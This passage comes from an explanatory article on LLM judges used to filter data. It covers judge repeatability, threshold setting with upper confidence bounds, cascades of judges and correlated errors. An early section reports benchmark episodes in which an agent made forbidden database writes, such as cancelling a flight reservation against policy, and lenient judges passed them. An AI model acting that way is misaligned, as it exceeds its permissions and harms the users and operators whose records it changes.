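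GPT-4.1-mini then judged each episode twice from the transcript, and an episode passed unless both verdicts were "fail". The benchmark's own program, which Im calls native scoring, compared the final state of the database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The judge's two verdicts were identical on 98.2 percent of episodes, but its final verdict agreed with native scoring on only 56.2 percent. The judge was more lenient in almost all the disagreements, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed.

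The judge's repeatability is high partly because the judge is lenient. It passed about 96 percent of all episodes, and two runs that each passed 95 percent at random would still agree on about 90 percent of them.

Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 episodes, without seeing any automatic verdicts. Weighted to represent the whole collection, their labels agreed with native scoring on 82 percent of episodes and with the judge on 58 percent. Native scoring, the answer key, was imperfect but much closer to the human labels than the judge was.

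In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden write, a change to the database when it should have refused. In a typical case, an agent cancelled a flight reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, both with and without the policy in its prompt. Because long transcripts had been shortened, Im repeated the test with complete ones. The judge then passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

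A simple rule-based check caught all 11 forbidden writes without using a language model. It compares whether the answer key includes a database change with whether the log shows one. It was bound to catch them all, because Im's definition of a forbidden write required a change where the answer key had none. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the human annotators considered the agent's decision about changing the database wrong. The check caught 24 of these, native scoring caught 40, and the judge caught 8. Most of those the check missed involved an expected change with the wrong content or timing.

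The check still shows the value of establishing simple facts without the judge. For example, the beekeepers could search every answer for the names of banned treatments and send the matches to an expert, regardless of the judge's confidence.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 forbidden writes when it had the full transcripts but no policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. As a filter, it would have achieved high purity by discarding most of the good episodes.

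### What repeated sampling can detect

Let *p* be the probability that the judge's verdict on a particular item is right in any one run. Two independent runs then give the same verdict with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Running a judge repeatedly on the same item reveals random error, but a judge that consistently misreads a rule gives the same wrong verdict each time. If the probability *p* that a single run is right is 0.7, two runs agree only 58 percent of the time, which reveals the judge's uncertainty. Taking the majority of 11 runs helps correct the random error, giving the right verdict about 92 percent of the time. If *p* is 0.02, two runs agree 96 percent of the time, but the majority is almost always wrong. Two runs would agree just as often if *p* were 0.98, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the judge is right.

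Running the judge more times only helps identify the verdict it gives most often. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs, which can itself be wrong.

The share of a judge's error that is random varies greatly. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched chatbots and found that 21.2 percent of the outcomes for individual prompts changed when the same judge ran again with nothing altered. Repeated runs would help there. At the other extreme, *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark passages in stories for readers in five African communities. For Hausa, the judge's runs matched one another with an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match), but they matched the human labels with a score of 0.08 when passages had to be identical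 and 0.20 when partial overlap counted.

Even an accurate judge repeats many of its mistakes. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge differed from each other on 3.3 percent of decisions. The runs differed from the human labels on 3.6 and 3.4 percent. If every decision was yes or no, these rates imply that both runs made the same mistake on about 1.9 percent of decisions. Comparing the runs would therefore have exposed only about half of the first run's mistakes.

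Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested self-consistency on a larger scale, with 50 answers per question. The models were answering exam questions instead of judging, but the confidence score works the same way. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the questions. Its majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions, compared with 52 percent of all questions, so a gate at 80 percent agreement would have lowered its error rate only slightly. The same gate would have helped the smaller GPT-4.1-mini more, lowering its error rate from 42 to 28 percent when it was asked to reason step by step.

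Repeating one prompt also can't show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out. A team could reword the prompt between runs, but many errors persist even then. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial exam questions in up to ten kinds of variation, including paraphrases, translations and reordered options. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78 percent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

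Consistent answers were still wrong less often, about 6 percent of the time compared with 34 percent for the rest. Keeping only the consistent answers, which made up 90 percent of the total, lowered the error rate by about a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample in each new domain before relying on such a filter, to see how many errors remain among the consistent answers.

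## How is the confidence threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

A stricter confidence threshold usually means that the accepted data contain fewer errors but more items are left undecided. With numerical confidence scores, a team can choose among many thresholds. It usually wants the lowest one that keeps the error rate under a chosen limit, but it can only estimate that rate from a labelled sample.

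### Choosing by how much data remains

The simplest method is to choose a threshold without measuring errors. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 900 computer scripts with expert-verified labels, then had it describe 157,126 others and label them malicious or harmless. They discarded unusable outputs, scripts whose label changed across three runs, and labels with a token probability below 90 percent, which left 101,277 scripts. Judging by the published counts, the confidence threshold removed between 16,000 and 19,000 scripts.

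Apostu and colleagues chose the 90 percent threshold from a plot of how many scripts each threshold would keep. They describe it as a balance between quality and quantity, and note that other tasks may need a different value. But the plot shows only quantity. Most scores were close to 1, so a strict threshold removed few scripts, but wrong labels can also have scores close to 1. They had verified labels for another 3,636 scripts, 89 percent of which the model classified correctly. The error rate among the high-scoring labels in that set would have been a better guide to the quality of the retained data.

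### Choosing by the observed error rate

A team with expert labels can choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate stays under the team's limit. This is better than looking at retention alone, but the true error rate will still often exceed the limit. At any one threshold, the observed rate is below the true rate about half the time. Searching for the lowest qualifying threshold makes an underestimate more likely, because it favours thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors.

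The remedy is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate stay under the limit. Suppose *n* labelled items reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with the experts on *k* of them. If the true error rate is *R*, the probability of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements is

P(*k* or fewer) = Σᵢ C(*n*, *i*) *R*ⁱ (1 − *R*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The upper bound *R*⁺ is the largest *R* for which this probability is at least δ, the risk of error that the team accepts. For 90 percent confidence, δ is 0.1.

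Suppose 200 verdicts reach the threshold and the error limit is 10 percent.

| Disagreements | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 16 of 200 | 8.0% | 11.0% | Fail |

Both observed rates are below 10 percent, but 16 disagreements are too many to show that the true error rate is also below 10 percent. If the true rate were exactly 10 percent, a sample of 200 would contain 16 or fewer disagreements about 21 percent of the time, and 12 or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. A sample can contain at most 14 disagreements and still pass.

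### The fixed-sequence test

The bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A team that tests many thresholds is more likely to accept a bad one by luck. It could divide δ by the number of thresholds, but that makes each test much stricter. Jung and colleagues avoid the stricter tests by using fixed-sequence testing, a method used in clinical trials.

1. Choose the error limit, δ and a list of thresholds before looking at the labels.
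2. Start with the strictest threshold and calculate *R*⁺ from the labelled items that reach it.
3. If *R*⁺ is within the limit, move to the next lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the judge can't be used at this limit.

Suppose the beekeepers label 500 new pairs for this test, again with a limit of 10 percent and δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Verdicts that reach it | Disagreements | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
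|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 19 | 7.3% | 9.8% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 320 | 28 | 8.8% | 11.1% | Fail |
| 0.75 | 400 | 31 | 7.8% | 9.8% | Not tested |

The beekeepers use 0.85, which gives 52 percent coverage. The bound at 0.75 is also under 10 percent, but they cannot choose 0.75 because 0.80 failed. If they had used only the observed error rate, they would have chosen 0.75 or lower.

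Because testing stops at the first failure, the team doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds. The team can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The chosen threshold therefore keeps the true error rate within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

Jung and colleagues note that errors tend to become more common as the threshold falls, which is why they test in this order. The guarantee holds even without that tendency. If confidence ranks verdicts badly, the test usually stops early and the team loses coverage.

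The test can also stop early if the first threshold on the list is so high that too few verdicts reach it. With a limit of 10 percent and δ = 0.1, at least 22 verdicts must reach the first threshold for it to pass, even if all of them are correct. A limit of 5 percent requires at least 45, and 1 percent requires at least 230.

### Tests of the guarantee

In 2024, Jung and colleagues tested the method on the TL;DR dataset of summaries, with 500 calibration items (the labelled items used to set the threshold). They aimed for 90 percent agreement with the human majority, at δ = 0.1, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

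| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges in turn, thresholds set by the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last row is a cascade, in which a cheap judge goes first and defers the items on which its confidence is too low. Mistral-7B judged every pair, GPT-3.5-turbo judged those that Mistral-7B deferred, and GPT-4-turbo judged those that GPT-3.5-turbo also deferred. Each judge has its own threshold, tested only on the calibration items that earlier judges deferred. Here δ does have to be divided by the number of judges, because any of the three tests could go wrong.

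The table compares a cascade with a single judge, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bound. Still, coverage was almost the same in the last two rows, while the success rate nearly doubled.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to improve the confidence scores used in the test in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They trained a small neural network to rank verdicts that match human labels above those that don't. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under prompts containing different sets of human-labelled examples. For Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, AUROC rose from 0.62 with simulated annotators to 0.70 with the network.

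This requires about 3,000 training examples per dataset, several times the size of a typical seed set. It is also slow, because with five examples from each of five annotators, the method as defined runs the judge 155 times on each item.

The next table gives results for a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B, with a target of 85 percent agreement and δ = 0.1. HH-RLHF contains human preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

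| Dataset | Simulated annotators: coverage | Simulated annotators: success | Learned ranking: coverage | Learned ranking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |

Learned ranking helped on all four datasets, but it reached the guaranteed 90 percent success rate on only two. With a second cascade, its success rates on the four datasets ranged from 43 to 82 percent.

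Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to agreement that doesn't rise steadily with confidence, but by the argument above, that should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Chance in the test sample may explain some of the shortfall. It can't explain the HH-RLHF result, where the procedure using token probabilities kept 58.6 percent of items and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. If calibration and test items came from random splits of the same data, the bound should have ruled out such thresholds at least 90 percent of the time. Something in the data or the implementation probably violated the test's assumptions. A team with enough labels can check its own implementation by repeating the procedure on random splits.

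### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration items must be a random sample of what the filter will process. If a forum archive supplies half of the calibration items but most of the corpus, the guarantee doesn't apply to the corpus. The calibration items must also have had no influence on the rules, the choice of judge or the confidence method. He and colleagues used all 1,000 of their seed pairs to edit rules, so they would have needed new expert labels for this test.

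Jung and colleagues tested one violation of the first assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating on answers from others. At a target of 85 percent agreement, the procedure still succeeded in 91.0 percent of runs, though coverage was 55.4 percent instead of 63.2 percent. But the change was mild, because all the items came from the same collection of chatbot conversations.

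For data that keep changing, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) proposes sending randomly chosen items to experts throughout the process. Its guarantee applies to the long-run error rate, including among items no expert reviewed, and holds however the data shift.

Even when the assumptions hold, up to one calibration in ten can produce a threshold that is too lenient, and a team can't tell from the calibration data whether its own threshold is too lenient.

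### From correct verdicts to pure data

The guarantee described so far covers all verdicts that pass the gate, including rejections, so it doesn't bound purity. Suppose 12 of 200 confident verdicts are wrong, which passes the test at a limit of 10 percent. If only 60 of the 200 are acceptances, and 10 of the 12 mistakes are among them, purity is 50 out of 60, or 83 percent. This can easily happen when most of the raw data is bad, because the many correct rejections keep the overall error rate low.

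To bound purity, a team has to run the whole test on acceptances alone. For each threshold, *n* is then the number of labelled items that the judge accepted with enough confidence, and *k* is the number of those that the experts rejected. In the example, the upper bound on the share of bad items is 24.5 percent, far above the limit.

Measuring purity requires expert labels only for items the judge accepts, so the team can run the judge on the corpus first and have the experts label a random sample of the accepted items. If the judge accepts a fifth of all items, this takes a fifth of the labels that a random sample of the whole corpus would need.

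### What to do with uncertain items

Discarding uncertain items, as He and colleagues did, is the cheapest option and suits a team with more raw data than it needs. It lowers recall and can also change the composition of the dataset. In Jung and colleagues' experiment on chatbot answers, human annotators agreed less on the items the judges deferred (81.5 percent) than on those the judges decided (90.2 percent). A filter that discards deferred items will therefore tend to remove contested questions.

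Experts can identify the good items among those the model is uncertain about. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses the model's label where its uncertainty is low and an expert's label elsewhere. It sets the threshold so that an upper bound on the finished dataset's error rate stays within a chosen limit. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the model's own error rate, because expert labels count as correct. If experts label 40 percent of the items and the overall limit is 10 percent, up to 16.7 percent of the model's labels can be wrong. *HyPAC* (2026) searches for pairs of thresholds that minimise total annotation cost under a similar limit.

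The third option is to escalate uncertain items to a stronger judge, as in a cascade. This can cost much less than using the stronger judge for everything, but it can also cost more. On chatbot answers, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per item. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2 to 60.9 percent.

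### JEV-as-a-Judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested escalation with recent models. JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI, returns a verdict and a probability for each allowed label, without writing any text. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments and typically answers in 0.15 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge in the study, costs about $12 for the same number and takes 1.9 seconds per answer.

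JEV did about as well as GPT-6 on tasks where the answer was evident from the text, such as judging chat quality or checking a claim against supplied evidence. It scored lower than GPT-6 on tasks where the judge had to work out the answer, by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

The HaluEval task resembles a filter because the judge accepts or rejects single answers by comparing them with evidence. Half of the 3,000 answers are correct. JEV accepted 94.4 percent of the correct answers and 19.9 percent of the wrong ones, while GPT-6 accepted 97.1 and 20.4 percent. JEV, the cheaper judge, therefore had slightly lower recall but the same purity, since about 83 percent of the answers each judge accepted were correct. However, many of the supplied labels are questionable. When the researchers rechecked 26 answers on which both judges disagreed with the label, the evidence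 didn't support the label in 24 cases.

In the main experiments, the judge had to pick the better of two answers. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the program averaged the probabilities. If the more probable answer's average reached the threshold, JEV's verdict was final. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

Li and colleagues set the threshold using 96 labelled pairs. They chose 0.9, the most lenient value at which the cascade was at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. They then applied this threshold, unchanged, to 1,610 other pairs.

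| Pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test: PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| Live test: JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

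Across all 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.7) at 41 percent of the cost. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes. But 83 percent of the pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV was already as good as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, the cascade cost only a third less than GPT-6.

This way of setting the threshold was also fragile, because it used the observed loss in accuracy without a margin for error. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In simulations with GPT-6, the cascade lost more than two points in 40 to 50 percent of draws when the threshold was set this way, and more labels didn't help.

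Li and colleagues therefore recommend a lower confidence bound. For each labelled pair, let *d* be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold qualifies if

mean(*d*) − 1.645 *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d*. With about 100 labels, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5 percent, and to under 1 percent when each benchmark had its own threshold.

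This bound is approximate. If the cascade and the stronger judge are right on exactly the same 100 pairs, *s* is zero and so is the formula's margin, but the true loss could still be as much as 3 points.

The last two rows of the table show results from a test of the improved rule on two new datasets. The researchers planned this test before running any model on the new data. One dataset, PPE, consists of pairs of answers to questions on mathematics, science, code and instruction following, with one correct answer in each pair. The other contains Claude's answers from JudgeBench. From each dataset, the researchers used 100 labelled pairs to choose the threshold for that dataset, then ran the cascade on the rest.

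The cascade's accuracy was identical to GPT-6's on both sets, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.7 points for the two combined. Because JEV was weak, the rule escalated 74 percent of the pairs, so the cascade saved only a quarter of the cost and almost no time. At the old threshold of 0.9, the cascade would have cost 62 percent as much as GPT-6 and lost about half a point of accuracy.

JEV's confidence was less reliable on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. RM-Bench presents the same content in different styles. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 7.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 1.5 percent when the right answer was more elaborate. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have been a percentage point less accurate than GPT-6. A threshold of 0.99 would have closed the gap, but only by escalating 76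 percent of the pairs. A filter for forum answers could have the same problem, since a long, confidently worded answer may be wrong.

The method failed on general prose with no reference text to check against. JEV's verdicts matched the human labels 53.5 percent of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, about chance, so no threshold could separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Escalating to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have helped much either, because it matched only 56 percent of the labels, with an average confidence of 0.96.

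These results compare the cascade with GPT-6 and don't guarantee any level of agreement with experts. A team that needs a given purity would still have to run the upper-bound test on the data the cascade accepts.

The approach doesn't depend on one vendor. Li and colleagues also tested 21 open-weight models, most with a similar interface. Six of the 21 were about as accurate as JEV, but Li and colleagues didn't test these models in a cascade.

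### Choosing which items experts label

A team can also use the model's confidence to choose which items experts label when it wants to estimate something about the whole dataset, such as its purity. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called confidence-driven inference. A model labels every item and gives a confidence for each label. Experts then label a sample that is more likely to include items with a higher predicted error. The method uses the expert labels collected so far to estimate how the model's confidence relates to its errors.

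Such a sample contains too many difficult items, so the estimate has to correct for that. For an average over *n* items, it is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*w vᵢ* + (*zᵢ*/*sᵢ*)(*hᵢ* − *w vᵢ*)].

Here *vᵢ* is the model's label, *hᵢ* is the expert's, *sᵢ* is the probability of selecting item *i* for an expert label, and *zᵢ* is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. The first term uses the model's labels for every item, and the second corrects them where expert labels exist. Dividing by *sᵢ* makes items that were unlikely to be selected count more. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, and it can fall to 0 if they are useless.

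Gligorić and colleagues tested this on five estimates about politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias, using GPT-4o. With 500 human labels, their estimates were as precise as those from about 650 to 2,100 randomly chosen human labels. In the global-warming task, 90 percent confidence intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone never contained the correct value, and the estimated effect was in the wrong direction.

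A simplified example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the beekeepers keep 10,000 pairs, 8,000 with high confidence and 2,000 with lower confidence. The experts label 100 from each group and find 4 bad pairs in the first and 20 in the second. The raw error rate is 24 out of 200, or 12 percent. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%, so purity is about 93 percent.

Labels collected this way can't be used directly in the fixed-sequence test. Its binomial formula assumes that every item above the threshold was equally likely to be selected, so the calibration sample has to be random.

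## Which errors get past confidence gates and agreeing judges?

A team can also catch a judge's mistakes by asking a second judge and keeping a label only if the two agree. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) combines this rule with confidence thresholds. It compares the resulting labels with expert labels to identify the errors that pass both checks.

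### Separate thresholds for matches and non-matches

A payment record often identifies a shop only by a garbled name and address. The judge has to find the shop in a list of 19 to 21 candidate records, or return no match if it isn't there. Experts at the payment company Mastercard had labelled 2,000 such queries, of which 1,304 had a correct record in the list and 696 didn't. The labels are meant for training smaller models, so "no match" labels go into the dataset too.

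Two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, judged every query. If both selected the same record with enough confidence, that record became the query's label. If both abstained, the label was "no match". All other queries went to a review queue.

A selection below the confidence threshold also counts as an abstention. Suppose both judges select the right record with a confidence of 0.84. At a threshold of 0.86, both selections become abstentions, and the query enters the dataset as "no match". A stricter shared threshold therefore removes doubtful matches from the positive labels but turns some of them into incorrect negative labels. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using one threshold for selecting and a lower one for abstaining.

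| Selection threshold | Abstention threshold | Wrong matches | Purity of matches | Wrong "no match" labels | Purity of "no match" labels | Overall purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 12 | 98.9% | 46 | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 5 | 99.5% | 86 | 88.7% | 94.6% |
| 0.86 | 0.80 | 5 | 99.5% | 46 | 93.4% | 96.9% |

Raising the shared threshold from 0.70 to 0.86 removed 7 wrong matches and added 40 wrong "no match" labels. At 0.98, the highest value tested, 1,265 of the 1,304 queries with a correct record received the label "no match". If the abstention threshold is higher than the selection threshold, the same query can receive both a match and a "no match" label. This happened to 19 queries with a selection threshold of 0.80 and an abstention threshold of 0.86.

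With the thresholds in the last row, the judges labelled 1,633 queries (81.7 percent), and 96.88 percent of those labels were correct. Of the 938 matches, 99.47 percent were correct, compared with 93.38 percent of the 695 "no match" labels. Compared with a shared threshold of 0.70, this gains little overall and loses 162 matches, 155 of them correct. Separate thresholds are mainly useful if a team needs very few wrong matches and also wants to keep the "no match" labels.

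When Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds on half of the queries and tested them on the other half, purity was only 0.14 points lower on average. But they had also chosen the models and prompts on the same 2,000 queries, so purity on new queries could be lower.

### Shared mistakes bypass review

The 46 wrong "no match" labels remain even at a threshold of zero, because in 43 of these cases neither judge selected any record. These labels went into the dataset without review, because the review queue held only the 367 queries that the rule left unlabelled. At least one judge had the right answer for 358 of those queries, so reviewers would see few of the mistakes that both judges made.

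At these thresholds, Muse used alone gave 88 wrong "no match" labels and Gemma used alone gave 69. If their mistakes were independent, both would have been wrong on about 5 queries (88 × 69 / 1,304), but both were wrong on 46.

A third judge would help only partly. GPT OSS 120B found a correct record for 14 of the 46 queries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 16, and together they covered 22. A team without expert labels also wouldn't know when to believe the third judge over the other two.

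Requiring Muse and Gemma to agree still helped. Each alone reached just under 95 percent purity, even at the best threshold that kept at least as many labels as the pair did. But Sonnet 4.5 alone labelled 1,983 queries, 350 more than the pair, and its 96.57 percent purity was statistically indistinguishable from the pair's.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10 percent of items. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of items and both are wrong on 1 percent. Keeping only the items on which they agree gives a purity of 81/82, or 98.8 percent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

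0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Judges agree | Purity of agreed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 1.0% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.20 | 82.8% | 2.8% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| 0.56 | 86.0% | 6.0% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

The judges agree more often as purity falls, so high agreement is not evidence that the agreed labels are right.

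The middle rows are realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. These three models were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the items, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers didn't help, since leading models from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40).

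A formula from survey statistics converts the mean correlation among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

By this measure, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2, and that adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and were scored against the majority view of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent. Keeping only the unanimous items discarded two thirds of the data, but it was still a useful filter, because the best single judge was right on only 71.8 percent of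 all items.

A confidence gate can make the problem worse, because other judges may share the errors that the first judge is most confident about. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with JEV, the fast classifier from the cascade described earlier. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with human ratings and checked the verdicts of three LLM judges on the same items. The judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 percent). The expected share was 50.3 percent, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and the same correct rating. When the test used a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5 percent of verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

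Some of these may not be real errors. On items rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. The overlap also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, where each question has an objectively correct answer, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra made only 15 of JEV's 75 errors. A second judge seems more useful when it can work out the right answer than when both judges have to guess how people would rate something.

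Asking the LLM judges for more reasoning didn't reduce the overlap in their errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's test (97.2 percent repeated), and using each provider's more expensive model barely reduced it (94.8 percent). Mixing strong and weak judges makes errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of leading and small open-weight models was only 0.07. But adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, and the three best models alone reached 93.3 percent.

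Another approach is to give less weight to judges that tend to agree with one another. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a statistical model that estimates these dependencies from the votes alone. On three tasks with ten judges, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability. On one of these tasks, judging whether a text is relevant to a question, it was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 82.0 percent for the weighted vote. Kohli found that weighting methods that ignore dependence recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues accounted for dependence when ranking items by how far to trust their majority verdict, but on eight sets of factual claims this was no better than a plain majority vote. No method that uses only the votes can separate a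 correct unanimous verdict from a wrong one, because the votes are identical in both cases.

### Length and formatting

Judges make some of the same mistakes because they have similar biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 percent of the time.

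Length had a less uniform effect. Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer a padded answer almost three times as long as the original (scores of 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was neutral, and Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. These are older models, and side-by-side comparison may exaggerate a bias that matters less when a judge sees one answer at a time.

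One proposed mechanism is a halo effect, in which polished writing raises a judge's scores on unrelated criteria such as accuracy. Google therefore recommends a separate judge for each criterion, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Rao and Callison-Burch had their LLM judges score criteria both separately and together and found shared errors equally common, but they didn't measure the effect on style bias.

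Soumik also asked each judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, and ran each comparison in both orders. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 points for Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. Soumik counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order, which may explain some of the improvement, since people also call some pairs ties.

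This bias would leave a filtered dataset with wrong answers that are longer and better formatted than those in the raw data. A team can remove the formatting before judging and restore it in the items it keeps. To check whether this is necessary, it can run the judge on about 100 seed items with and without formatting, count the verdicts that change, and compare that count with the number that change when the same prompt runs twice.

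### Leniency and harshness

Voting does little to correct the leniency that Jain and colleagues found in models judging comments on students' programs. A majority vote of all 14 models rejected only 19.2 percent of the invalid comments. Letting any four models veto a comment raised this to 30.9 percent, while 95.5 percent of the valid comments still passed. In the earlier example with 925 valid comments out of 1,000, about 94.5 percent of the comments kept after the veto would be valid, half a percentage point more than with a typical single judge. Choosing the number of votes for a veto also required human labels.

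*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that judges are lenient partly because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. This happens often because models make many of the same mistakes. The paper compared over 350 models, and on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Judges can also be too harsh. On a set of essays by learners of English, human raters put 36.3 percent of their ratings in the top two levels of a five-level scale. JEV and the three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study put at most 4.2 percent there, so a filter that kept only the top two levels would have discarded most of the essays it was meant to keep. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they haven't tested this. The direction of the bias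 varies by task, so a team has to measure it on its own seed set. If the judge still ranks good items above bad ones, the team can then correct for the bias by moving the threshold.

### Preference for text from related models

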